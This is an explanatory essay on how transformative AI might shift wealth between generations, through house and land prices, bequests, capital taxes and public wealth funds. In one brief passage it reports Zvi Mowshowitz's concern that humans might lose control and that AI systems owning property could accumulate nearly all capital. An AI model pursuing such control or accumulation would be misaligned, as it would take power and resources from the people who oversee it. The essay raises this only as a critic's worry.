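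Studies of earlier share offerings found much smaller effects. *Cash to Spend* (Hartman-Glaser, Thibodeau and Yoshida, 2018) compares homes near Californian companies that went public between 1993 and 2017 with homes further away. Prices within 10 miles of the headquarters rose by an extra 1.0 percent after a company filed for its offering and 0.8 percent after it sold the shares. The published version puts the effect at 0.7 to 0.9 percent. Research described by Rice Business finds that expensive homes worth $590,000 rose by $3,900, or about 0.7 percent, in postcodes within two miles of the headquarters but not in the company's own postcode.

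The Diff's *The Surprisingly Weak IPO-Housing Effect* examines IPOs and takeovers that suddenly enriched many people in one place. Prices of the most expensive third of homes rose by an extra 0.26 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Facebook's 2012 IPO was an exception. Over the following year, prices in the area rose 14 percentage points more than in comparable places, though other buyers were also active there.

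Anthropic's offering is much larger relative to the local housing market than Facebook's was. Facebook's staff received about $5.8 billion after tax, when yearly home sales in the Bay Area totaled about $50 billion. Anthropic's staff held about $235 billion of shares and options at the offer price. At the same 45 percent tax rate, that leaves $129 billion, nearly three times the value of all the homes likely to be sold in the San Francisco area in 2027 (34,430 sales at about $1.33 million each).

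The company has only about 5,300 employees. If each bought a home there in the same year, they would account for 15 percent of sales. They will have to put most of their money elsewhere, and the effect should appear first in the most expensive neighbourhoods.

Small price changes around the date of a public offering also don't prove that an industry has no effect on land prices. As The Diff points out, sellers may wait for the offering before they list their homes, while staff who expect to be rich spend more in advance. Tens of thousands of well-paid jobs can push up prices for years before any company goes public, and comparing prices just before and after the offering misses most of that increase.

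### Why ordinary homes might gain little

Trammell and Patel doubt that owners of ordinary houses will share in the gains from AI. A cheap house near Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots, chips or energy, and the very rich will compete for beautiful beaches before they compete for that house. Trammell and Patel think buyers pay mainly for the building, which ages, and in cities for being near other people, rather than for the land itself. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect both the building and nearness to other people to matter less.

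This claim and the finding that land accounts for most of the rise in house prices can both be right about the past, because "land" means different things in each. In Knoll and colleagues' calculation, it includes everything that makes a location desirable, such as nearby jobs, schools and friends. The two sides disagree about whether people will still pay so much to live near one another once machines do most of the work.

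San Francisco's recent history suggests that much of the price of city housing comes from being near work. The city lost more than 60,000 residents between 2020 and 2022, when technology companies let staff work from home. Its population began to grow again in 2024, as AI companies hired and required most staff to come into the office at least some of the time. If those companies replaced their staff with AI, the housing demand from those workers would disappear. People might still pay to live near other people, culture and good weather, so prices might hold up better in attractive cities than in commuter suburbs.

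Cheaper construction would also hurt many existing owners, and it would help the young most where planners permit new homes. If robots halved the cost of building, a new house with $40,000 of land and $200,000 of building would cost $140,000 instead of $240,000 on the edge of a city with plenty of land. Owners of older houses there would have to compete with that price, so they would lose up to $100,000 each and first-time buyers would save the same amount. In a city that permits no additional homes, buyers would compete for the same number of houses as before, so the price would hardly change and the saving would go to the owners of building plots.

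As with shares, AI could lower the price of land even while raising its rent, if fast growth pushes up the discount rate. If that rate rose from 5 to 9 percent, a field whose rent was expected to stay constant would keep its price only if that rent were 80 percent higher. A higher rate reduces the price of land more than that of short-lived chips. The lower land price would help first-time buyers less than it appears to, since mortgages would also cost more.

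Trammell and Patel expect land to become very valuable eventually, if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world. But distant rents add little to today's prices. If investors learned that land rents would double 50 years from now, prices would rise immediately by about 9 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent, or about 1 percent at a rate of 9 percent. Most of today's 65-year-olds would gain no more than this initial rise.

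Sites for data centres and power plants could gain value much sooner. At Montana's price of roughly $1,100 an acre, 1,000 acres cost $1.1 million. A company spending $27 billion on data centres, the sum Meta borrowed with a single bond, could pay a hundred times that price and still spend only about 0.4% of its budget on land. The owner of one of the few sites with a strong grid connection can therefore charge a great deal. Elsewhere, competition keeps prices down, since machines that need no workers can operate almost anywhere. The windfall goes to a small number of landowners, and retired couples in the suburbs gain nothing from it.

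If Trammell and Patel are right, AI would raise the value of shares more than that of homes, the asset the typical older American owns. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. An AI boom that raised share prices and left house prices flat would widen the gap between rich and poor pensioners, but it would at least leave young people able to buy a home. A boom in land prices would be worse for young tenants, who would pay more of their income to people who already own property.

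### What a tax on land would do

A land value tax is a yearly charge on the value of a site, regardless of what is built on it. Landlords bear the tax themselves because it doesn't reduce the amount of land, and they already charge as much as tenants will pay. A tax on buildings leads people to build less, and the resulting shortage raises rents, so tenants end up paying part of it.

Price of a site = (yearly rent − yearly tax) / discount rate

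A site that earns $10,000 a year is worth $200,000 at a discount rate of 5 percent. If the government announces a permanent tax of $4,000 a year, the price drops at once to $120,000. Someone who buys the site the next day pays the tax but still earns 5 percent, because the site cost $80,000 less. Whoever owned the land at the announcement bears the whole cost. If the tax were announced ten years before it began, that owner would still lose about $49,000 on the day of the announcement.

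Older people own more land, so as a group they would pay most of the tax. Young people who have yet to buy would need a smaller deposit and could benefit from how the government used the revenue, for instance to lower taxes on wages.

A land tax would be hardest on young people who had just bought a home. Suppose the tax lowers the price of a $400,000 house to $320,000. A 70-year-old without a mortgage loses $80,000 but still has a valuable home. A 35-year-old who bought last year with a 10 percent deposit loses the full $40,000 deposit and owes the bank $40,000 more than the house is worth. A government could spare recent buyers by taxing only future increases in land value. Owners would keep their past gains, and the tax would still collect much of any windfall from AI.

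Trammell and Patel like the tax because it neither slows growth nor drives investment abroad, but they see two problems. Assessors find it hard to separate the value of land from that of improvements, such as a farm's irrigation system. The tax can also raise only limited revenue, because land and other natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, and nobody would want to own land taxed at more than its full rent. At that share, taxing all the rent in a country with an average income of $80,000 would raise $4,000 per person a year, less than the $5,000 yearly payment in Benzell and Ye's simulation.

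Trammell and Patel's figure of 5 percent for land's share of income may be too low for rich countries. Housing accounted for nearly 10 percent of net private income in the G7 by 2010. Knoll and colleagues calculate that land makes up half of a home's value. If it also accounts for half of housing income, residential land alone provided almost 5 percent. Even if land's total share were 10 percent, income from land would replace only a small part of the wages that transformative AI could eliminate.

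How much a land tax could raise later depends on how well other inputs can stand in for land. Suppose land earns 5 percent of income and the supply of everything else grows tenfold:

| Elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs | Land's share of income afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (gross complements) | 34% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 (gross substitutes) | 2% |

The past two centuries look more like the lower rows. Output in rich countries has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, while the share earned by natural resources has fallen far, partly because high land prices encouraged inventions that save land, such as the skyscraper. Housing since 1950 looks more like the top row. A government that relied on land rents to compensate young people for their losses would be assuming that AI will make the whole economy behave like the housing market.

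## Inheritance and gifts within families

Inheritance and gifts could compensate the young without any tax. Nearly all of today's 65-year-olds will be dead in forty years, and most of what they haven't spent will go to their children. The gap between generations would then be temporary, though the gap between people with rich parents and people without would last. This argument holds only if older people pass on much of what they gain from AI, and do so early enough to help their children.

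### What caring parents would do

Suppose a mother has $120,000 a year, her adult son has $40,000, and she cares about his spending as much as her own. She gives him $40,000, so each spends $80,000. If AI then cuts his pay by $20,000 and raises her dividends by $20,000, she gives him $60,000 and both still spend $80,000. If she cared less about his spending, she would give less, but the shift in income would still not change what either of them spends, as long as she was already giving him something.

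The economist Robert Barro formalized this idea in 1974. Abel and Kotlikoff rank it among the major theories of saving in *Does the Consumption of Different Age Groups Move Together?* If real families behaved this way, the division of gains between generations would hardly depend on which generation owned the machines.

### What families do in practice

*Is the Extended Family Altruistically Linked?* (Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff, 1992) is the best-known test of whether relatives pool their money. Kotlikoff thinks they do not. The paper used an American survey that keeps interviewing children after they leave home. If relatives pooled their money, a person's spending would depend on the whole family's income and not on who earned it. Instead, a person with 10 percent more income than a relative spent about 2.4 percent more on food. The 1989 working paper reports that this prediction also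 failed for rich parents with poor children, the families where one would most expect help.

Food is a weak test because people buy it even when money is short. Choi, McGarry and Schoeni (2016), in *Consumption and the extended family*, repeated the test with nearly all household spending from 2005 to 2011, and the 2.4 percent rose to about 4 percent. In a related calculation, a household's spending was 5.3 percent higher when its own income was 10 percent higher, and 0.8 percent higher when its relatives' income was 10 percent higher.

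Even generations that live together do not fully pool their income. Hayashi (1995), in *Is the Japanese Extended Family Altruistically Linked?*, studied two-generation households in Japan. When the older generation brought in a larger share of the income, the household spent more of its food budget on cereal, seafood and vegetables, which older people prefer.

Gifts respond just as weakly. Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997) studied the fifth of adult children who receive money from their parents in a given year. *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children* (Altonji and Villanueva 2003) reports their finding that the gift grew by about 5 cents for each extra dollar the parents earned and shrank by about 8 cents for each extra dollar the child earned. If AI moved a dollar of income from child to parent, the parent would therefore give back about 13 cents, compared with the full dollar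 in Barro's model.

Parents might instead plan to share their wealth when they die. Altonji and Villanueva estimate that parents pass on about 4 cents of an extra dollar of lifetime resources to their adult children, a little over half of it in bequests. Richer parents pass on more. Parents spend about five times as much of the dollar on raising and educating their children, and about 85 percent of the link between parents' and adult children's resources comes through earnings. This weakens the objection, because parents today mainly give their children the ability to earn a wage.

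The 4 cents is probably too low for an AI windfall, which would reach many people late in life, when they have less time to spend it. Hurd and Smith used the share boom of the 1990s to estimate how expected bequests respond to wealth. According to Altonji and Villanueva, Hurd and Smith found that when older households' wealth rose 10 percent, the bequests they expected to leave rose about 13 percent. At that rate, a widow with $1 million who expected to leave $400,000 would expect to leave about $52,000 more after a $100,000 windfall. But people can change their plans, and share prices crashed soon after the survey.

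Parents also tend to divide bequests equally, whatever each child earns. A daughter who lost her career to AI would usually inherit the same amount as a brother with shares in an AI company.

### How much altruism the young would need

Ghazanchyan, Goumilevski and Mourmouras (2024), in *Automation and Welfare*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), add bequests to Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, in which better machines enrich the old and cut the wages of everyone who comes later. A parent in the new version cares about a child's welfare as well as their own:

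Parent's total welfare = welfare from own spending + φ × child's total welfare

Here φ (phi) measures altruism. It is 0 for the selfish parents of the original model and 1 for a parent who cares about the child's life as much as their own. The child's welfare includes concern for the grandchild, and so on through later generations.

Let R be what a dollar of savings is worth a generation later, and 1 + n the number of children per parent. Bequests grow from one generation to the next when

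φ > (1 + n)/R

The condition printed in the paper is φ > 1/[1 + R/(1 + n)], which gives a lower threshold. This appears to be an algebra mistake, since the paper's starting equations lead to the condition above, which also fits its simulations better. In the main example, each parent has one child and machines become 35 percent more productive. R rises from 2.8 to 3.5, so the threshold falls from 0.35 to 0.28. Families with φ at 0.3 leave no bequests before the improvement but start to afterwards, and each generation is then richer than the last. If the improvement is only temporary, this growth stops.

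Better machines therefore make parents more willing to leave money, because each dollar benefits the child more. The effect is much stronger in Sachs and Kotlikoff's own example, where machines become ten times as efficient and R rises from 5.0 to 15.8. The threshold of φ above which parents leave money then drops from 0.20 to 0.06. A parent with φ at 0.1 would leave nothing before the improvement and about 4.7 after it, out of an old-age income of 36.3. The young worker's wage falls by only 2.7, so this child would be better off overall.

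Below the threshold, parents would rather take money from their children than give them any, but they cannot leave a negative bequest, so they leave nothing. Their children start adult life with only a wage, which machines have reduced, and leave nothing in turn. For these families, the original model's losses continue forever, while richer and more generous families grow wealthier every generation.

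Ghazanchyan and colleagues cite research in which about half of all households plan to leave an estate. In a version of their model with schooling, they set altruism so that half of families can leave a bequest, then tax 5 percent of rich families' machines to help pay for poor children's education. The transfer raises poor families' incomes by making people more skilled, but those skills may be worth little if machines have them too.

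The paper also concludes that AI, unlike ordinary automation, benefits every generation. In its AI simulation, machines that assist skilled workers improve by 16 percent, while machines that replace unskilled workers improve by only 6 percent. When both improve by 16 percent, the young are again worse off. Transformative AI would probably improve both kinds of machine.

### How much Americans inherit, and when

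The research firm Cerulli Associates expects Americans to pass on about $124 trillion between 2024 and 2048. The table combines figures from Cerulli's *Unpacking the Great Wealth Transfer*, *$54 Trillion Will Transfer to Widows Through 2048* (2025) and *Preparing for the Great Wealth Transfer* (2025).

| Expected US transfers, 2024–2048 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total | $124 trillion |
| To heirs | $105 trillion |
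| of which to Generation X | $39 trillion |
| of which to millennials | $46 trillion |
| To charity | $18 trillion |
| Part of the total that goes to a surviving spouse first | $54 trillion |

Such forecasts are very uncertain. Three years earlier, Cerulli had projected $84 trillion for a period of the same length. *Wealth is going 'woke,' says UBS* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the bank UBS expects about $80 trillion over two decades. *The Average Inheriting Family Will Receive $515,000* (Tiarsmith, 2026) gives only $36 trillion for the baby boomers.

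Most heirs are no longer young when they inherit. Pringle reports that the inheriting generation is mainly Generation X, whose members are now between 46 and 61. If a mother has a child at 28 and dies at 85, the child is 57. If the father dies first, his share often goes to her rather than to the children. An inheritance at 57 can pay for retirement, but it comes too late for a first home or for the years when savings have longest to grow. A 30-year-old usually can't borrow against a future inheritance, because parents can change their wills or spend the money.

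The amount inherited each year is small compared with what older people own. ThinkAdvisor's *With $124 Trillion Set to Transfer Through 2048, Are Wealth Managers Ready?* (2024) estimates it at about $2.5 trillion, rising to more than $4 trillion around 2036. The current amount is less than 2 percent of the $140 trillion held by people over 55. Their wealth grew by more than $23 trillion in the two years to mid-2026, while heirs, many of them also over 55, received about $5 trillion. A boom can therefore widen the wealth gap between age groups several times faster than inheritances narrow it.

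Some of the wealth will be spent on care late in life instead of reaching heirs. *The Great Wealth Transfer is Billed as a Financial Tidal Wave* (Schroeder, 2026) names such care as one of the main influences on who inherits, along with race and geography. At an assumed $10,000 a month, two years in a nursing home cost $240,000, more than half of what the typical family aged 65 to 74 owns. The same bill would take only 6% of a $4 million fortune, so care costs make inheritances more unequal than the wealth they come from.

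The richest tenth of boomer households own most of their generation's wealth. CBS News' *The massive boomer wealth transfer will mostly benefit the already affluent* reports that Visa expects most of the money to go to younger people who are already rich. The $515,000 average in Tiarsmith's title is only for families that inherit, and the title also states that most millennials will get nothing.

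Inheritance would eventually pass much of an AI windfall to younger cohorts, but it would do little for the typical 25-year-old now and would widen wealth gaps within their generation in dollar terms. Lifetime gifts arrive sooner but would also widen those gaps. Today a person without an inheritance can still catch up by earning more than heirs do, but that may no longer be possible with transformative AI.

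### Trammell and Patel's world without catching up

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel (December 2025), describes how younger generations catch up today. Each generation's savings pay for equipment that makes the next generation's work more valuable, so young people who inherit nothing still benefit from other people's capital. If machines no longer needed workers, those savings would no longer raise the value of young people's work.

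Nearly all income would then come from capital, so incomes would be about as unequal as the ownership of productive assets. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel put it well above 0.9 for shares. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 if everyone then saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no good or bad luck. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

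The division of wealth would keep changing because families save and invest differently. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn a 10 percent return, but one reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other reinvests half. After 50 years, the first has 6.5 times as much as the second. Falling returns on capital used to slow the growth of high-saving families' fortunes, but would no longer do so under full automation. Rich families also tend to earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies.

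Risk matters too. Suppose an investment doubles or halves each year with equal probability:

- Someone who puts everything into it typically ends up where they started.
- Someone who never touches it and holds cash doesn't grow at all.
- Someone who moves money every year to keep exactly half in it typically grows by 6 percent a year.

The third investor follows the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth. Trammell and Patel argue that, over a long enough time, nearly everything would belong to people who started rich, saved most and invested roughly like this.

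Among children born in the same years, wealth would eventually depend on how much their parents had per child and how much of it they passed on, and little on talent or education. If a family spent its fortune, neither it nor its descendants could earn it back. Trammell and Patel don't predict that people without capital would become poor in absolute terms. Wages might be very high, but they would be a tiny fraction of what owners received.

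### Three replies

Even if AI could do everything, robots' products would be cheap but not free, so a person with no wage and no assets would still need somebody to give them money or goods. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, overlooks this when he argues in *AI and the Human Condition* that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, and it hardly matters who owns the robots.

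Thompson's better argument is that people will keep paying for work done by humans. Farming employed 81 percent of American workers in 1810 and about 1 percent two centuries later, and as it shrank, workers moved into jobs nobody had imagined. Thompson expects human art, company and performance to gain value because humans provide them. In a footnote added to the essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel argue that full automation requires only that people accept machine-made alternatives readily enough not to shift their spending to human work as machine-made goods become plentiful, even if robots don't do every job. Whether the young gained or lost in the *Robots* model depended on the same question. If Thompson is right about tastes, a 25-year-old's ability to work for the next forty years remains a valuable asset, and it doesn't have to come from a parent.

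In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes the claim that labour's share of income will approach zero, showing that this would require one of two extreme conditions. Either machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital grows forever because its return never falls below what savers demand. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes machines obsolete. If equipment loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return on top, every new machine must earn 33 percent a year, however many already exist. Otherwise investment levels off, with capital owners perhaps receiving 70 or 80 percent of income.

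This weakens the forecast for the 22nd century more than it does the worry about today's young. With owners taking 80 percent, inheritance would still matter far more than it does now, although wages could be higher than today's if the economy had grown enough.

Albrecht also warns that a tax on capital would hurt workers during the transition. If savers insist on 5 percent after tax, a 50 percent tax means capital must earn 10 percent before tax. They invest less until it does, and workers with less equipment earn lower wages. This holds as long as production needs both machines and workers. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, where machines replace workers, saving has no effect on the long-run wage, so such a tax would not reduce it.

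Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but thinks the scenario leaves out the larger dangers. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz lists unstated assumptions in the essay, including that humans survive, stay in control and remain the main owners of capital. AI systems that can own property would probably invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it. Existing property rights might not survive such a change either. Thompson makes a similar point about the law.

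If those assumptions held, Mowshowitz would worry less than Trammell and Patel do. In his view, the world would be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort, and someone with plenty need not mind that others own galaxies. But he shares the fear that great wealth turns into political power. The young would then depend on a vote to redistribute, at a time when neither their work nor their military service gave them leverage.

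### Longer lives and trusts

Medicine that extends life would delay inheritance. If a parent lives to 110 instead of 80, a child born when the parent was 30 inherits at 80 instead of 50. At a 10 percent return, an untouched fortune grows 17-fold during those extra 30 years. Trammell and Patel imagine people who are orders of magnitude richer in their last two or three decades than for most of their lives. They add that parents may therefore give away much more while they are alive, since keeping it all until death would look absurd. Past behaviour suggests that many would give too little, although parents have never had to make this choice when their children's wages were close to zero.

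Trusts can further delay heirs' access to the money. A trust holds assets for heirs under rules set by the giver, so children can own a fortune without being free to spend it. Sagalow (2026), in *When wealthy clients don't trust heirs with the money*, reports that the most common condition on an inheritance is a minimum age. Trammell and Patel expect more families to restrict their heirs, because one extravagant generation could ruin all the later ones. AI might make the rules easier to enforce. Heirs have often squandered large fortunes, and by preventing this, trusts would remove one of the few remaining ways for outsiders to catch up.

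Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American foundations generally must spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were several times higher.

### Taxing what people leave

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't escape it by investing elsewhere. They also recommend taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, and expect this to reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. People care less about money for their heirs than for their own future. According to research by Kopczuk and Lupton that the essay cites, about half of what people leave is left over because they died sooner than they had planned for. A woman who saves enough to live to 95 and dies at 82 was saving for herself, so a tax on her estate would not have changed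 her plans much.

This also answers part of Albrecht's objection, because the tax would fall partly on wealth people would have built up anyway. But it would fall most heavily on the deliberate half of bequests, which comes largely from the rich. Kotlikoff expects rich older people to move capital abroad for their heirs if a government threatens to take it.

Heirs, who are mostly in their fifties or older, bear most of the cost of an inheritance tax. Young people without rich parents gain if the government spends the revenue on them. A 20 percent tax on the $2.5 trillion now passed on each year, with no exemptions or avoidance, would raise $500 billion, or roughly $1,500 per American. That is less than a third of the yearly payment in Benzell and Ye's simulation. Exempting ordinary estates would reduce the revenue, though an AI boom would increase it over time.

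The tax is also slow to raise money. If a 65-year-old's shares double in 2027 and that person lives to 90, the government collects nothing on the gain until 2052, when today's 25-year-olds will be 51. Mowshowitz objects that advanced medicine might keep the very rich from dying, which would leave nothing to tax. Even with normal lifespans, a tax that applied only at death would encourage parents to give earlier. Some people would then receive money while they are young, but they would mainly be the children of the rich. Taxing lifetime gifts at the same rate would remove this way of avoiding the tax, but it would also remove a reason for older people to share their gains sooner.

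## Public wealth funds

An inheritance tax raises nothing until owners die. A government could instead take part of an AI windfall as soon as it appears and put it in a public wealth fund (also called a sovereign wealth fund), a pool of assets the state owns on behalf of its citizens. It could then pay young people out of the returns. Sachs and Kotlikoff propose this approach as the remedy for the losses in their model.

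In the example followed earlier, machines suddenly become ten times as efficient, which enriches the old and cuts the wages of everyone younger. The scheme then works like this:

1. When the machines improve, the government takes 0.25 machines from the old, a third of the 0.75 they own.
2. Those machines earn 5.67 that period. The government spends 0.25 on replacing them, because machines last only one period, and gives the other 5.42 to the young.
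3. The young now have 7.69 instead of 2.27, so they save more than three times as much and retire on the high return.
4. In every later period, the public machines earn 3.95. The government again spends 0.25 on replacements and gives 3.70 to whoever is young.

The table gives the steady level of consumption that would be as good as each generation's whole life.

| Generation | No breakthrough | Breakthrough, no fund | Breakthrough and fund |
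|---|---|---|---|
| Old at the breakthrough | 5.59 | 9.53 | 8.75 |
| Young at the breakthrough | 5.59 | 4.51 | 15.29 |
| Born later | 5.59 | 3.14 | 10.51 |

(Sachs and Kotlikoff's own table again reflects a different production function. There, 0.25 machines are 22 percent of the total, and the three generations end up at 10.48, 19.32 and about 16.4, compared with 5.76 before the breakthrough.)

A much smaller levy would prevent the losses. If the government took a ninth of the machines, the old would give up about 5 percent of their income, and later generations would be as well off as if the machines had never improved.

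This would be harder in practice than in the model, where the return works out at 9.6 percent a year over 30 years however much people invest. A fund that earned 5 percent a year would have to be about four and a half times as large to pay out the same amount. The old in the model also don't expect the levy. If they did, they might save less beforehand, or put their money into skills, which the government can't confiscate.

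### Who gives up the shares

Norway and Alaska filled their funds with money from oil that the state owned, whereas shares in AI companies already have private owners. No private shareholder had to give anything up for the oil funds, although taxpayers at the time went without tax cuts or public services that the money could have paid for.

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $100 each and the state wants half of it. If the company issues 100 new shares and gives them to the state, the company is worth no more than before, so each share falls to $50. Existing holders lose $5,000, and the fund gains the same amount. If the state instead buys 50 shares at the market price, existing holders keep their whole windfall. The fund pays $5,000 for shares worth $5,000, so it can expect only the market return from then on.

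A government that runs a deficit would have to borrow to buy shares. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that economists on both left and right have warned against this. If the United States borrowed $1 trillion at a real interest rate of 2.75 percent and earned 5 percent on shares, it would make $22.5 billion a year, or about $66 per American. That profit is payment for taking a risk. If share prices halved, taxpayers would owe $1 trillion and own $500 billion of shares, and younger people would have more years of payments ahead of them.

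Giving a public wealth fund free shares costs older people most, because they own most of the shares that lose value. But some young people would pay too. A 50% share levy, for instance, would cost Anthropic's staff more than $100 billion at the offer price.

### Taxing capital or spending instead

A yearly tax on income from capital can cover every kind of asset, but it is harder to say who pays it. The share in the earlier examples has a price of $100 and a $4 dividend that grows by 1 percent a year. If a permanent tax takes a quarter of the dividend and investors still require a 5 percent return after tax, the price falls to $75, and whoever owned the share when the government announced the tax bears the whole cost.

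This result applies to profits from something rivals can't copy, such as a dominant AI model or a well-connected site. If production still needs workers, a tax on ordinary machines falls partly on them, because investors build fewer machines, as Albrecht warned. If savers have nowhere better to put their money, they may accept a lower return, and then the tax also falls on today's 25-year-olds as they save for retirement.

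Trammell and Patel's case for taxing capital depends on their forecast of full automation. Once nearly all income came from capital, a tax on wages would raise almost nothing, and Albrecht's warning about wages would matter much less. Taxing larger fortunes at higher rates would slow the process by which the richest and thriftiest families come to own nearly everything.

A weaker form of the revenue problem could appear much sooner. Anthropic (2026) notes in its economic policy framework that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital. If income shifted from workers to owners, tax revenue would therefore shrink relative to the economy just as more people needed support.

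The main difficulty with a capital tax is that owners can invest elsewhere. If they can earn 5 percent after tax abroad, investments in a country that takes a quarter of the income have to earn 6.7 percent before tax. Usually the outflow stops because each remaining machine has more workers to operate it and earns more. Machines that need no workers don't become more productive when others leave, so the outflow could continue until local land or electricity became cheap enough to make up for the tax. The owners of that land would then bear much of the tax.

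That is why Trammell and Patel want countries to coordinate. In Benzell and Ye's simulation, a corporate tax in a single country left everyone there worse off. A government can also tax its residents on all their assets, in any country. Owners then save no tax by moving a data centre abroad, although they can still leave the country themselves.

A consumption tax avoids this problem because it depends on where people spend, not where they invest. If a new tax adds 10 percent to all prices, a 65-year-old who planned to spend $400,000 of savings can buy only what $364,000 would have bought before. The tax is therefore partly a levy on existing wealth. A 25-year-old with $8,000 in savings loses about $700 of purchasing power and will pay the rest of the tax out of future wages. New savers keep the full return on their money, since the tax takes the same fraction whether they spend now or later.

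A consumption tax works less well on the largest fortunes. A billionaire who reinvests nearly all their income pays very little for decades, while a poor pensioner pays the tax on everyday purchases such as food. Social Security rises with prices, which would protect many poorer Americans, and an equal payment to everyone would give people who spend little more than they paid in tax. Anthropic lists broad consumption taxes, a higher tax on capital gains (the profit from selling an asset) and levies on AI use as possible revenue sources, but does not yet recommend any of them.

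### How much a fund can pay out

A fund's payout rule determines how people alive now share the money with people born later. To keep pace with the economy, a fund can pay out roughly its return minus the economy's growth rate each year. If a $7 trillion fund earns 5 percent after inflation and the economy grows by 2 percent, the fund can pay out 3 percent. That is $210 billion a year, or about $620 for each of 340 million Americans.

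The $7 trillion is Senator Bernie Sanders's estimate of the size of the fund he proposed in June 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). His press release promises more than $1,000 per person, based on the bill's 5 percent payout. At that rate the fund keeps its purchasing power but stops growing, while the economy keeps growing. The table assumes a constant population and adds a more generous payout rule for comparison.

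| Yearly payout, percent of the fund | Per American, first year | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $620 | $920 | $1,360 | $3,010 |
| 5 | $1,030 | $1,030 | $1,030 | $1,030 |
| 7 | $1,440 | $960 | $640 | $290 |

Payments under the 3 percent rule overtake those under the 5 percent rule after about 26 years, when today's 65-year-olds would be 91. Over 60 years, a 25-year-old would collect about $70,000 in total at 3 percent and $62,000 at 5 percent. But if the 25-year-old could invest the payments and earn a 5 percent return, the higher payout would be worth more to them as well, because more of the money arrives early. A cautious rule therefore mainly helps people who are not yet born and can't vote for it.

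### Norway and Alaska

The two best-known funds, Norway's and Alaska's, follow very different rules. The size of Norway's fund is from Zuckerman, and the size of Alaska's is from the summary of Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

| | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over $2 trillion | Over $89 billion |
| Size per resident | About $390,000 | About $120,000 |
| Main rule | Spend up to about 3 percent a year over time | Draw about 5 percent a year |
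| Where the money goes | The national budget | Residents' dividends and the state budget |
| Yearly benefit per resident | Up to about $11,700 in public spending | A $1,000 dividend in 2025, plus public spending |

Norway's rule allows the government to spend the fund's expected return after inflation. The government put this at 4 percent when it introduced the rule in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. Spending the full return after inflation should preserve the fund's purchasing power once the oil money ends, but the fund would shrink relative to a growing economy. Norwegians don't receive cheques from the fund, so the division between generations depends on how much of the budget goes to pensions and how much to schools.

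Alaska pays residents of all ages a dividend from its public wealth fund. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Lawmakers set the amount each year, and since 2018 they have also used the fund to pay for ordinary state services. A $1,000 dividend for every resident takes only about a sixth of what lawmakers can draw from the fund. The dividend therefore depends on the state's other spending that year as well as on the fund's investments.

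The dividend has not led Alaskans to stop working. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, compares Alaska with a weighted average of similar states. It finds no fall in the share of people with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One possible reason is that residents spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs and offsets any reduction in how much people want to work. But $1,000 or $3,000 a year is too little to live on, so the result is weak evidence about payments large enough to replace a wage.

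Norway's fund is far larger relative to its population than any fund American politicians have proposed. The $7 trillion fund Sanders proposed would hold about $21,000 per person. To match Norway's $390,000 per person, the United States would need a fund of about $133 trillion, nearly as much as everything Americans over 55 own.

### What companies and politicians have proposed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, outlined an "American Equity Fund" in the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give the fund new shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to all adult citizens. Altman estimated that each would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade.

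Existing shareholders would bear much of this levy at once. Each share's claim on profits would shrink by 2.5 percent a year, so the $100 share in the earlier example would fall to about $62 if investors still required a 5 percent return. New projects would have to earn about 7.5 percent to leave shareholders with 5 percent, which would discourage investment.

OpenAI returned to the idea in less detail in its April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper calls for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. OpenAI describes the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

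The stakes companies might give voluntarily are small. Fortune (2026) reports that industry sources expect donations of 1 to 5 percent of a company's shares. OpenAI may give the US government 5 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), although the talks were at a very early stage. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 per American. A 3 percent payout would give each person about $5.50 a year.

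President Trump has supported the general idea without settling on a plan. In 2025 he ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to draft proposals for a wealth fund. In June 2026 he said that he would ask AI executives about "giving back something to the public", and that the public would become "very rich" as a result. The White House had released no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the shares into accounts owned by individuals.

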